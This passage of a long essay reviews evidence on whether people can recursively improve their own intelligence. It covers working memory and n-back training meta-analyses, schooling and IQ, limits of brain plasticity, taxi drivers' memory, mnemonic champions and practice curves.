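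Critics reanalysed the same studies and found a gain of 0.13. The gain was 0.21 against passive controls and 0.09 against active controls, and the latter was not statistically significant. They objected that the original analysis compared only final scores. In one study, only the control group improved, but the analysis counted the result as a success for training because the trained group, which had started ahead, still finished ahead.

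Defenders of the original estimate adjusted for starting scores and still got an effect of 0.24. They attributed the discrepancy to the critics, who had counted some control groups several times and, in an extended version of their analysis, included a large study that didn't use n-back. The defenders also disputed the placebo explanation. If passive controls had done badly because nobody encouraged them, they should have improved less between tests than active controls, but they improved more, by 0.28 against 0.08. The effect was larger in studies with passive controls because trained groups in those studies also improved more than trained groups in studies with active controls, for reasons nobody had identified.

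This makes Gwern's explanation for the gains in *Dual n-Back Meta-Analysis*, that passive controls don't try on the second test, less likely. But if n-back training raises intelligence, it should do so whatever the control group is doing. An effect that shrinks when researchers use a stricter design probably comes at least partly from something other than the training.

A later and much larger analysis, *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016), covered 145 comparisons from 87 publications, including many kinds of working memory training besides n-back. According to the summary in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, training improved performance by about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or near copies of them, about 0.3 on other working memory tasks, and less than 0.1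 on tests of reasoning, language and arithmetic.

The small remaining effect on reasoning came largely from the weakest studies. Clark and colleagues note that the five largest gains all came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group and only one reasoning test. In four of the five, most of the apparent benefit came from an unexplained drop in the control group's scores. In studies with active controls and at least 20 people per group, the average gain was 0.01. People's gains in reasoning were also unrelated to their gains in working memory, which suggests that one did not cause the other.

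Sala and colleagues then did a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of other meta-analyses. It covered working memory training, video games, music lessons, chess lessons and exercise games, with nearly 22,000 participants. The average far transfer effect was 0.12. It fell to 0.04 when they kept only studies with active controls, and to zero when they also corrected for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish successes more readily than failures.

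The result of exactly zero calls for some caution because Sala and colleagues often chose the estimate closest to zero when the various corrections gave no sign of a real effect. But the figure of 0.04 doesn't depend on that choice, and it is less than one IQ point. They also found that results hardly varied between children, adults and older people, or between types of program, beyond what chance would produce. This makes it less likely that some program has large effects that are lost in the average. Near transfer did vary, with children gaining two or three times as much as adults on untrained memory tasks.

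Newer reviews have not changed the picture much. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 55 studies of 3,492 healthy people and compared two types of training. In span training, people recall a list after a short delay. In updating training, which includes n-back, they keep revising what they hold in mind. Updating training improved outcomes beyond working memory by 0.12, and span training by 0.01, so updating may be the better exercise. But Sala and colleagues also found 0.12 before they excluded studies with passive controls, and Fu and colleagues required a control group but not an active one.

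Trials give little reason to expect far transfer from cognitive training in people whose memory has begun to fail, though such people might have more room to improve. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, reviewed eight randomised trials with 722 people who had mild cognitive impairment, a decline greater than normal ageing but short of dementia. Far transfer averaged 0.23 straight after training (margin of error −0.35 to 0.81), and fell to 0.00 when they left out one trial. At least twelve weeks after training ended, it was 0.02. No trial had a low overall risk of bias, so these figures can't exclude a modest benefit.

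Some individual results are more encouraging. In *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, older adults practised updating their memory, switching between tasks and suppressing distractions. They then improved more than a comparison group at remembering to do things later, such as buying pens while at the shops. That would be useful in daily life, but it draws directly on the trained skills. *Unraveling the Link Between n‐Back Working Memory and Algebraic Ability in Adolescents* found that teenagers who were better at n-back were also better at algebra, but that training them on n-back did not improve their algebra.

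### Two years of practice

These programs may be too short. The median working memory study gives people about eight hours of training, whereas D_Malik's claim was about a year of total commitment. *Training Working Memory for Two Years* (Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm, 2022) tested a longer program, in which German pupils, aged nearly 15 on average, practised once a fortnight for two school years. The 112 trained pupils in the final analysis completed an average of 39 of the 40 one-hour sessions, and 113 others took only the tests at the beginning and end.

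The pupils practised three tasks. One was n-back with positions on a grid. In another, memory updating, they saw several digits, applied a series of additions and subtractions to them in their heads, and entered the results. In the last, a new letter appeared with a number about every two seconds, and pupils judged whether the number gave the letter's place in the alphabetical order of the letters shown so far.

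They got much better at all of this:

| Test | Trained, before | Trained, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory updating | 25% | 59% | 27% | 39% |
| N-back | 50% | 77% | 56% | 62% |
| Alphabetical order | 47% | 60% | 49% | 52% |

Watrin and colleagues also estimated a common factor, which is whatever the three tasks all measured, and found that training had raised it by 2.37 standard deviations. On an IQ scale, that would be more than 35 points. If working memory drives reasoning, a gain that large should have clearly raised scores on a reasoning test.

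The training made almost no difference. On tests of verbal, numerical and visual reasoning, the trained pupils' scores rose by 7.3 percentage points and the control group's by 6.5. The estimated effect of training was 0.08 standard deviations on fluid intelligence and −0.10 on crystallised intelligence, meaning learned knowledge. Neither effect was statistically significant.

Watrin and colleagues suggest that the pupils learned to use their working memory more efficiently without gaining capacity. For instance, a player who learns to see a run of squares as a single shape will do better at n-back without being able to hold more in mind. This helps with similar tasks but little else. The three tasks are quite different, so it is odd that scores on all of them rose together. But the common factor came from new versions of the tasks the pupils had practised, so the study doesn't show that their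 working memory improved on other tasks.

The study had weaknesses. The researchers couldn't assign pupils at random, the control group was given no alternative activity, and 43 per cent of those who began the training were missing from the final analysis. Most of these problems would tend to make training look better than it is, because keener pupils are probably more likely to stay in a demanding program. But the trained pupils also started with somewhat lower reasoning scores, and fewer of them attended the most academic type of school. If they would otherwise have fallen further behind, the study could have missed a small benefit from training.

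The study is also a limited test of D_Malik's claim, because its forty hours of training, spread over two years, add up to one working week. That is a long program by the standards of the field, and it shows that five times the usual amount of training doesn't produce transfer where the usual amount fails. But it can't show what would happen to someone who did little else for a year.

### Larger doses and longer follow-ups

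The COGITO study in Berlin, which Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger reported in 2010, came closer to that. In about a hundred daily one-hour sessions, 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties and 103 aged 65 to 80 practised twelve tests of speed, working memory and memory for events. The younger group then improved by about 0.2 standard deviations more than a control group on reasoning tests they had not practised. When 80 of the younger adults returned two years later, they still had an advantage in reasoning and memory.

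Watrin and colleagues, who modelled their tasks on COGITO's, call it an exception to the general lack of strong evidence for far transfer. COGITO's participants trained daily, for more than twice as many hours as theirs, and on a wider range of tasks, any of which might explain the difference in results. However, COGITO's control groups were passive, so motivation could account for some of the gain. Even taken at face value, the gain from a hundred hours of training was equivalent to roughly three IQ points. Recursive self-improvement would require those three points to make the next hundred hours noticeably more productive, which COGITO didn't test.

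The ACTIVE trial in the United States was far larger but much less intensive. Beginning in the late 1990s, it randomly assigned about 2,800 people aged 65 and over to ten sessions of training in memory, reasoning or visual processing speed, or to no training. Each course improved the ability it trained but did little for the other two. Ten years later, the reasoning and speed groups still did better than the control group on tests of the ability they had trained, but the memory group no longer did.

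The latest follow-up, by Coe and colleagues in 2026, used insurance records to track dementia diagnoses over twenty years. Of the people who had taken speed training and later refresher sessions, 40 per cent were diagnosed with dementia, compared with 49 per cent of the control group. Their risk was about 25 per cent lower after the analysis accounted for time to diagnosis. Memory training, reasoning training and speed training without refreshers showed no such benefit.

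A few weeks of training that delayed dementia would be very valuable, but this result calls for caution. Only people who had completed most of the original course were eligible for refreshers, and people who keep appointments in their seventies may be healthier to begin with. The analysis also compared several training groups with the same controls, which raises the odds that one would appear to work by chance. If the effect is real, the training slows the loss of ability in old age, which would help a human foom last longer but would not start one.

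### Does any training speed up learning?

All these studies measured whether people scored higher on a test after training. A foom depends more on whether training helps people learn the next thing faster. A single test could miss this, because someone might start a new task at the same level as everyone else and then improve more quickly.

Daphne Bavelier's research group thinks action video games help people learn unfamiliar tasks faster. In these games, which are mostly fast shooting games, players track many objects, ignore distractions and make decisions under time pressure. Bavelier and her colleague Shawn Green reported in 2003 that such games improve visual attention. They later proposed that players learn new tasks faster because they become better at working out what matters in them.

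In 2021 Zhang, Bavelier, Green and colleagues tested that proposal directly. They had people play either action games or slower games for 45 hours, then gave them two new tasks to practise, one visual and one involving working memory. The action-game players improved faster at both. The researchers then ran a larger experiment with a plan they had registered in advance, and measured what participants expected to gain. The action-game players again learned faster.

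These results come closer than any others in this literature to showing an increase in the learning rate, and the comparison group had an active alternative. But critics have doubted the wider research on action games for years. Boot, Simons and colleagues argued that people who play a fast game expect to do better on fast visual tests, so another game is not always an adequate placebo. Measuring expectations was a response to this problem. Hilgard and colleagues (2019) argued that publication bias had inflated the reported benefits. In the second-order meta-analysis, the effect of action games on adults' scores on other cognitive tests was 0.10 against active controls, and zero after correction for publication bias.

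Faster learning and unchanged test scores could both be true, since most of the tests in that meta-analysis measured how well people performed on one occasion. But Zhang and colleagues used short laboratory tasks that call on some of the same skills as the games, such as picking out a target quickly, so their results don't show that shooting games help people learn Portuguese or statistics. The experiments also covered only one round, so they can't show whether such gains lead to further gains.

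Evidence from ordinary study suggests that the rate at which people learn may be hard to change. Koedinger and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.3 million observations of students practising mathematics, science and languages with educational software. Students in the lower half of a class got about 55 per cent of answers right at first, and those in the upper half about 75 per cent. Yet nearly all improved at about the same rate, by roughly 2.5 percentage points for each opportunity to practise a skill.

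Students who already knew more didn't learn appreciably faster, which suggests an exponent p close to zero in the growth equation. But this compares different students, so it can't show what would happen if one student's ability rose. The software also gave everyone well-designed exercises with immediate feedback. Self-improvers have to find their own books and devise their own exercises, so their learning rates might differ much more.

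### What a year of school adds

School gives people far more training than any of these programs. Watrin and colleagues point out that it provides several hours of practice a day for many years on a wide variety of tasks, which is what critics of short programs have asked for.

It does seem to raise intelligence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education adds between one and five IQ points. Clever children tend to stay at school longer anyway, so they relied on three kinds of study that try to separate cause from effect:

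- Studies that tested the same people before and after they differed in schooling gave about 1.2 points a year.
- Studies of reforms that forced pupils to stay at school longer gave about 2.1 points.
- Studies of children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling, gave about 5.2 points.

The last figure comes from children tested while they were still at school, when what they had learned was fresh. Studies of the reforms are a better guide to lasting effects, because many tested people decades later.

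Higher IQ scores don't necessarily mean higher general ability, since an IQ test is a collection of tasks and school may help with some more than others. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined this with 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took a range of tests at about 70. Those with more education did better than their childhood scores predicted. A model in which education directly improved several specific skills, without raising the general factor behind all of them, fitted the results best. That would still be a benefit, but it gives less support to the idea that schooling improves people's ability to learn in general.

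### Accumulating and compounding

If each extra year of school added two IQ points, six extra years would add 12. If the gains compounded, with each year's gain 10 per cent larger than the last, the total would be about 15.4. Telling these two cases apart would require precise estimates for people who had received several extra years by chance, and most of the reforms added only a year or two. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob left open the simpler question of whether one year's gain adds fully to the next.

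The economist James Heckman has argued that children who learn more early on get more out of later teaching. Early education can also be used to test whether this holds for general intelligence. If it does, the gap between children who received an early boost and children who didn't should widen over time.

When a program raises young children's IQ scores above those of a control group, the gap usually closes after the program ends. In the Perry Preschool project, which began in Michigan in 1962, researchers assigned 123 poor children to two years of high-quality preschool or to a control group. The preschool children soon had an IQ advantage of more than ten points, but they lost nearly all of it within a few years of starting school. Protzko (2015) found the same fade-out across 39 randomised trials of programs that tried to raise young children's intelligence. He concluded that the advantage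 disappeared mainly because the children in the programs lost ground afterwards, not because the control children caught up.

The mutualism model predicts this fading of the gains when a temporary boost leaves the underlying ceilings and links unchanged. The gains may also have faded because ordinary schools gave these children too little to build on, in which case continued good teaching might have preserved them. A self-improver could in principle keep training, but much of the effort would then go into maintaining earlier gains.

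As adults, Perry's children earned more and had fewer arrests than the control group, decades after the difference in IQ had vanished. Heckman and colleagues attribute much of this to lasting changes in behaviour, such as less aggression and rule-breaking. Those changes could well have compounded, since a child who stays out of trouble gets more schooling and better jobs. But the growth would have come through other people and institutions, without any lasting rise in general intelligence.

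## What brain studies and long practice show about the limits of plasticity

The first of the four objections to D_Malik's post was that the brain's plasticity cannot sustain exponential growth in its power to process and store information. Failed training programs don't prove this, because a better program might have improved the same brains more. Recordings from animals as they learn, and studies of people who practised for hundreds or thousands of hours, are more direct evidence of the limits.

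The objection combines three kinds of change. A brain can change its connections, as it does whenever someone learns. It might also change the rules by which connections change, which would alter how quickly it learns, or add capacity, meaning more storage or faster processing. Changing connections is enough for iterative self-improvement, but a foom would need better rules, more capacity, or learned methods good enough to have the same effect.

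In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky distinguished the brain's connections from the rules that change them. A commenter objected that brains aren't constant, since people grow new cells in the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, and blind people who read braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that by "constant brains" he meant brains with constant adaptation algorithms, such as one for rewiring through reinforcement.

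The brain's learning rules also change somewhat. Neurons adjust how readily their connections change according to how active they have recently been, which neuroscientists call metaplasticity. But the best-understood adjustments prevent runaway activity, because a neuron that has been very active needs stronger input before its connections strengthen further.

Animals can also learn better ways of learning while the underlying rules stay the same. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of puzzles in which one of two objects hid food. At first, their second try at a new puzzle was little better than a guess. By the end they got it right about 97 per cent of the time, because they had learned to stick with an object that had food under it and to switch from one that didn't. Their learning rate rose greatly, but it had a ceiling because a single try is enough to show which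 object hides the food.

### Plenty of room, but a narrow entrance

Storage is probably not what prevents a human foom. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the upper limit of the brain's capacity at about 50 terabytes, based on roughly 10¹⁴ connections and 5 bits to record the strength of each. By the paper's estimate, a person who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Adding everything in the genome brings the total to about 5 gigabytes, so the brain could have up to 10,000 times the storage it needs.

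Exponential growth would use up even that margin after about 13 doublings. But intake is a tighter limit than storage. If someone can absorb at most 10 bits per second, their knowledge can grow at most linearly, however much they already know.

The figure of 10 bits comes from asking how many different outcomes a person could choose between in a given time. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist's rate is 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected similar estimates for many activities, including several world-class performances:

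| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The differences within the table are small compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that the eyes alone take in. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, considered the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. The result also depends on what counts as part of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) points out that hitting a key slightly harder adds nothing to a typist's rate, because it doesn't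 change the text.

A more important limitation here is that bits don't measure quality. A grandmaster and a beginner who each choose one of thirty legal chess moves both produce about 5 bits, though one move may be far better than the other. So a fixed rate doesn't cap ability, though it does limit how fast instruction and feedback can reach a learner. In the growth equation, it limits k, the overall speed, but doesn't determine p, the strength of the feedback.

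People also think about one thing at a time. Even grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine a hundred lines at once would have an enormous advantage. Zheng and Meister found no convincing explanation for this limit. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can make simple perceptual decisions, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. A shortage of neurons therefore doesn't explain the limit, so some kind of training might loosen it. But the champions in the table have trained for years and still process information at only a small multiple of 10 bits per second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

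### Brakes on the adult brain

Young brains go through critical periods, when experience shapes their circuits unusually easily. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, explain that this happens because certain brakes on plasticity, including inhibitory circuits and the pruning of surplus connections, have not yet matured. In adults these brakes are active. Researchers have partly released them in animals with drugs and genetic changes, but cognitive training involves neither.

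The brakes protect what a brain has already learned. Many memories share connections, so a change that helps with a new task can damage an old one. For the same reason, an artificial neural network that learns one set of associations and then trains only on another can lose most of the first. A brain that changed its connections twice as readily might learn twice as fast and also forget twice as fast. In the version of the growth model that includes forgetting, k and d would both double, and when p is below 1 the person would reach the same final level sooner.

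Makin and Krakauer dispute the usual interpretation of stories about dramatic rewiring after injury, which is that the brain has far more freedom than this. They accept that experience strengthens and weakens connections throughout life, but they deny that the brain reorganises, by which they mean that an area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts doing a kind of computation it could not do before.

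One example comes from mice, whose brains have a separate patch of cortex for each whisker. After a stroke destroyed the patch for one whisker, neighbouring patches were expected to take over its job, but no additional neurons in them began responding to that whisker. Some neurons there had already responded to it before the stroke, and these began to respond more strongly, but only when researchers plucked the mouse's other whiskers so that it had to rely on the remaining one.

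Experiments on newborn ferrets are harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain. Surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eyes into the hearing pathway, and the auditory cortex developed patches that responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex normally does. The ferrets could detect lights through the rewired pathway, and lost much of that ability when researchers destroyed the rewired cortex. Makin and Krakauer reply that the auditory cortex detects signals anyway. Nobody had shown that the ferrets used the line-sensitive patches to tell one angle from another.

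Their definition of reorganisation is strict, and a person could improve a great deal without meeting it. Writing is less than 6,000 years old, so nobody's brain evolved to read, yet a small area on the left side becomes specialised for written words in people who learn to read. The psychologist Goldstone's explanation, in *Building Inner Tools*, is that people solve new problems by reusing regions that evolved for other purposes.

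He also describes Susan Barry, a neuroscientist who could not combine the views from both eyes to see depth. She learned to do so as an adult by making her eyes converge on coloured beads at different distances. Her case shows that adults can sometimes gain abilities that most people develop in infancy. It may still fit Makin and Krakauer's account if neurons that combine the two eyes' signals had survived unused, as the whisker neurons had.

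### Which patterns monkeys can learn to produce

Brain-computer interfaces let researchers test plasticity more precisely. In *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014), two rhesus macaques moved a cursor to one of eight targets using only the activity of their motor cortex. Electrodes picked up 85 to 91 signals, each from one or a few neurons, and a computer translated them into cursor movements. Because the researchers wrote the translation, they could change it and know exactly which patterns of activity would move the cursor to a target.

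Neurons in a network don't vary independently, because some share inputs and fire together while others suppress each other. About ten patterns of joint activity accounted for most of the recorded neurons' shared variation. The researchers used the term "intrinsic manifold" for the range of activity these patterns can produce. Suppose two neurons always fire together. A monkey can easily learn to steer the cursor with the sum of their activity, but if the cursor responds to the difference, it won't move until the monkey learns to fire them separately.

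The researchers then changed the translation in two ways. In 42 sessions, familiar patterns still worked but moved the cursor in new directions, and the monkeys regained good control within hours. In the other 54, the monkeys needed patterns outside the manifold and learned little or nothing. The researchers had matched the two kinds of change for how badly they disrupted performance at first and for how much individual neurons would have to adjust, so neither factor explains the difference.

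The monkeys also did not get better at learning over the course of the study. This result is one of the few direct measurements of whether repeated learning speeds up later learning in the brain. But it comes from only two animals and one brain area, and nobody was trying to teach the monkeys how to learn.

In a follow-up described in the Simons Foundation's *Neural 'Recycling' Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018), Matthew Golub and colleagues found that even when the monkeys learned successfully, they reused patterns they already had and attached them to different movements, although other patterns would have worked better. Simulated networks had a similar difficulty in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, where changes outside the manifold caused larger errors than changes within it, whether or not the simulation forced activity to stay there.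 This suggests that the constraint comes from neurons being connected to one another and has little to do with monkeys or motor cortex in particular.

These limits applied over a few hours. Sadtler and colleagues thought several days of practice might help, and in 2019 Emily Oby and colleagues confirmed it. Their monkeys practised over several days, with the new translation introduced in steps, and learned to produce patterns outside their existing repertoire. So the existing network limits how quickly new patterns can appear but does not prevent them.

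A foom would start with each new pattern making the next one easier to learn, so that the days needed fell from one pattern to the next. The experiments so far show that monkeys can learn new patterns, but not that they get faster at learning them.

### Nearly 6,000 hours of London streets

To earn a licence, London taxi drivers must memorise about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest, which they call "the Knowledge". In *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) scanned and tested 79 trainees at the start of their training. Three to four years later, they retested the 39 who had qualified and 20 who had failed but agreed to return. The controls were 31 men who were not trainees.

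The groups began with similar IQs, memory scores and brain scans. By the end, the back part of the hippocampus had grown in those who qualified but not in the others. Those who qualified had trained an average of 35 hours a week over 39 months, or nearly 6,000 hours in all. That is about 700 times the training in a typical working memory experiment, and it comes closer than any such experiment to the total commitment D_Malik had in mind.

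The effects on memory were narrow. The qualified drivers judged distances between London landmarks better than the controls, but so did the trainees who had failed. On the other tests, of working memory and memory for words and pictures, the qualified drivers did no better than anyone else, and they reproduced less of a complicated drawing from memory after half an hour than the controls did.

Earlier studies had found the same weakness, which makes it less likely that this one bad result among several tests was chance. In *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, qualified drivers also remembered fewer new word pairs than controls, and the front part of their hippocampus was smaller, especially in those who had driven longest. *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* reports, among other weaknesses, that drivers were slower to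 learn where sixteen objects sat on a table. Retired drivers show the opposite pattern, so these weaknesses may be reversible.

The drivers seem to have lost some of their ability to learn new associations in gaining their expertise. That is a bad trade for a self-improver. But the Knowledge is a huge body of facts about a single city, and training in general methods might not cause the same loss.

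The study also can't separate the effects of training from those of talent and persistence. Trainees chose to enrol, and those who qualified had studied twice as many hours a week as those who didn't. Woollett and Maguire suggest that the trainees who qualified may have had a genetic predisposition to plasticity.

### Growing and shrinking back

Studies that scan people repeatedly suggest that learning does not add capacity to the brain the way exercise adds muscle, despite the growth in the drivers' brains. Elisabeth Wenger and colleagues had right-handed people practise writing and drawing with their left hands for seven weeks. Grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, expanded in the motor cortex for about four weeks and then partly shrank back, while the participants' skill kept improving.

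*The learning-relative hemodynamic modulation of cortical plasticity* summarises Wenger's theory that the brain first makes more connections than it needs, then keeps the efficient ones and removes the rest. On this theory, the tissue swells only temporarily. That counts against the idea that each skill leaves a person with a bigger brain, but it also helps explain how people can keep learning for decades in a skull of fixed size.

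The evidence is still limited. *Cortical changes during the learning of sequences of simultaneous finger presses* says only that grey matter may follow this course during motor learning. Woollett and Maguire scanned the taxi drivers only twice, so they could have missed a peak between scans.

Brain structure appears to affect how fast people learn. *Gray matter volume is associated with rate of subsequent skill learning* found that differences in relevant brain areas were related to how quickly people learned a new skill that involved coordinating movement with vision. For this to allow recursive improvement, practice would have to change those areas in ways that speed up later learning. The study found that learning does change brain structure, but in a complicated way that depended partly on how long people practised and how well they did.

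### Eighty digits and six letters

Most people can repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported that a student known as S.F. had raised his span from 7 digits to 79. He practised for about 230 hours over 20 months, hearing one digit per second.

S.F. was a keen runner, and he turned groups of digits into running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He turned digits that made no sense as times into ages or dates. Later he arranged the groups into larger groups so that he could retrieve each one. But when the researchers switched from digits to consonants, his memory span fell to about six.

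*Neural evidence for the use of digit-image mnemonic in a superior memorist* describes Chase and Ericsson's skilled memory theory, which holds that people like S.F. convert random items into meaningful codes and retrieve them through a hierarchy of cues. The codes rely on long-term knowledge, so they get around the limits of working memory without changing those limits. S.F. knew many running times but had no equivalent for strings of letters.

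He didn't take in information any faster on the last day than on the first either. The digits came at one per second, and a random digit carries about 3.3 bits, so his rate stayed at about 3.3 bits per second. He had learned to sustain that rate for more than a minute instead of a few seconds.

Champion memorisers use similar methods. Many use the method of loci, imagining a familiar route and placing each item at a landmark along it. Martin Dresler and colleagues tested 17 top competitors, who remembered nearly 71 of 72 words after twenty minutes, compared with about 40 for untrained people. They then divided 51 novices into three groups (Goldman, 2017, *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say*). One group trained online in the method of loci every day for six weeks, another practised working memory tasks, and the third did no training.

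Before training, the novices remembered between 26 and 30 words. According to Neuroscience News' *Memory Brain Hack*, those who learned the method of loci gained 35 words on average, compared with 11 for those who practised working memory and 7 for those who did nothing. The loci group then remembered almost as many words as the champions, and still did four months later. Scans taken while they rested showed that the coordination of activity between memory-related regions had become more like the champions', especially in those whose memory improved most.

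Memory training provides some of the most encouraging evidence for people hoping to improve their minds. Six weeks of training in the method of loci more than doubled the number of words that ordinary people could remember, while active controls improved far less. Each group had only about 17 people, but *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, a 2025 meta-analysis, also found a large benefit, averaging 0.88 standard deviations. It rated the evidence as low or very low in quality.

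However, the champions' skill is limited to memorising lists. Dresler's colleague William Shirer said that they lose their car keys as often as anyone else. Children who spent 22 days learning to turn digits into images also got better at remembering digits, but *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory* reports that the gain generalised little.

Much as with the monkeys, people progressed fastest when they applied existing abilities to a new purpose, such as memory for places in the method of loci or knowledge of running in S.F.'s case. Zheng and Meister call the memory palace an "esoteric hack" that fits an unnatural task to the brain's natural design. A person could collect many such hacks, but they would compound only if some made it easier to find or learn others, and a better memory for lists helps little with that.

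### Why practice slows down

When people practise one task for a long time, they usually improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom showed in 1981 that a power law fits many such curves:

T = aN^(−b)

Here T is the time a person takes to do the task, N is the amount of practice, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.3, doubling the practice cuts the time by about 19 per cent. Halving the time takes about ten times as much practice, and cutting it to a quarter takes about a hundred times as much.

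Speed, 1/T, grows in proportion to N^b. If we treat speed as the ability x in the growth equation dx/dt = kx^p, then p = 1 − 1/b, which is about −2.3 when b is 0.3. Each doubling of speed therefore makes further improvement about five times slower. This puts practice on a single task much further from a foom than if ability had no effect on learning (p = 0).

Andrew Heathcote and colleagues argued in 2000 that the power law is partly an illusion created by averaging people who learn at different rates. They found that an exponential curve usually fits individuals better. On an exponential curve, each hour of practice removes a fixed share of the gap between a person's current time and their best possible time, so the gains still shrink as the person approaches a fixed minimum.

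A person's improvement can slow for reasons other than the limits of their brain. Edward Crossman found in 1959 that cigar makers kept getting faster for about two years, then levelled off near the minimum time their machines allowed. S.F. stopped improving several times, then started again after inventing better ways to group the digits. Over long practice, people often improve, level off, and improve again when they find a better method.

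A flattening practice curve doesn't prove that people can't foom, mainly because a self-improver would abandon a method once its returns fell and look for another. But growth would speed up only if each new curve rose higher or arrived sooner than the last, and we can't tell from the shape of a single curve whether that will happen.

### Is the brain already close to its best?

The LessWrong respondent who thought the brain was near a local maximum argued from evolution. If a small change could make people much better at learning without drawbacks, some of our ancestors would probably have had it by chance. They would have had more surviving children, and by now nearly everyone would have it. Any remaining improvements should therefore either have drawbacks or be too different from the brain's present design for evolution to reach in small steps.

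This argument is weaker where modern life differs from the conditions in which people evolved. In the respondent's example, an ancestor whose brain used more energy to support a better memory might have starved in a famine, whereas someone today could just eat more. Evolution also favoured people who left descendants, which is a different goal from learning calculus.

Energy limits what the brain can do. The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest, and studying harder barely changes that. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* argues that evolution has brought the brain almost to the physical limit of efficiency. It estimates that the brain uses 3 watts for computing and communication, and that the laws of physics require at least 2.37 watts for the same work. If so, the brain could do only about a quarter more of this work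 with the same power.

But the figure of 2.37 watts depends on how much information the brain processes. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 2.37 watts corresponds to erasing 8 × 10²⁰ bits per second. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections passes a few signals a second, that is around a million bits per signal. Zheng and Meister put the information in a nerve impulse at about 2 bits. With a figure closer to theirs, the brain would be far from the physical limit. The estimate therefore gives little support to the claim that there is no room for improvement.

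The evolutionary argument is about the design that people inherit, so it is a better objection to rapidly improving the brain itself than to improving what it has learned. Reading, arithmetic and the method of loci are all large improvements that evolution had no time to build in, but people acquire them through training.

### What better teaching might do

One LessWrong commenter is much more optimistic about what the brain's flexibility allows. The commenter accepts that people start with a prewired network, but believes that anyone whose brain works near the human baseline could learn most of what makes general intelligence valuable, including what IQ tests measure. In this view, a human brain could even hold a superhuman AI's skill and knowledge, though less efficiently. The commenter thinks people lack the right training material, which would have to be dense, personal, and constantly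 adjusted to what the learner already knows. The commenter doubts that n-back is good training and sees it only as a hint that something better might exist.

Goldstone's account of how people change their own perception gives this view some support. People can't rewire themselves directly, but they can wait for a lucky variation and reward it, design exercises that target a weakness, or copy an expert. For example, musicians train their ears to hear particular intervals. Each gain in control makes the next exercise more precise, and Goldstone thinks expert perception takes hundreds of rounds of this. This is recursive self-improvement in the sense used here, but he describes it as slow, and his examples stay within particular skills.

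The storage estimates also support the commenter's view, since a brain that could hold 50 terabytes has room for a great deal of skill. The difficulty is how slowly people absorb information. Someone who studied for ten hours a day for ten years, absorbing 10 bits every second, would take in about 160 megabytes. At that speed, taking in a terabyte would require about 25,000 years without a break.

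Those figures don't rule the idea out, because a small amount of information can make a large difference. The human genome is less than a gigabyte, and learners work out much more than anyone tells them. If the important part of expert thinking fits into a few megabytes of well-chosen examples, a person could absorb it in months. The commenter admits that nobody knows how to produce such material. Doing so might require a detailed model of the learner's brain, help from a superhuman AI, or hundreds of years of study.

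Researchers could test a modest version now. They could record how experts in several fields work through problems, and build software that tracks what each learner understands and uses that to choose the next example. Half of a large group of volunteers would use the software for several hundred hours, while the other half spent the same time with good ordinary tutors. Both groups would then study subjects new to them, without the software. If the commenter is right, the first group should learn the new subjects faster, and should still do so a year later. If they excel only in the fields they practised, the training will have failed to transfer, just as S.F.'s practice with digits did not improve his memory for letters.

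Researchers could look for the same effect in the brains of monkeys. The monkeys would learn a series of cursor controls that each required patterns of brain activity outside their current repertoire, practicing each for as many days as they needed. A steady fall in the days needed to learn each new control, compared with monkeys that had spent the same time using familiar controls, would be the first direct sign that a brain can get faster at extending what it can do.

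## The cost of finding the best way to think

The second objection to D_Malik's post was that the effort needed to find the best way to think grows exponentially, and that the search must be repeated whenever anything changes. The third was that each brain needs its own method. If that is true, it strengthens the second objection, because people can't save effort by copying each other's methods.

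### Twenty habits

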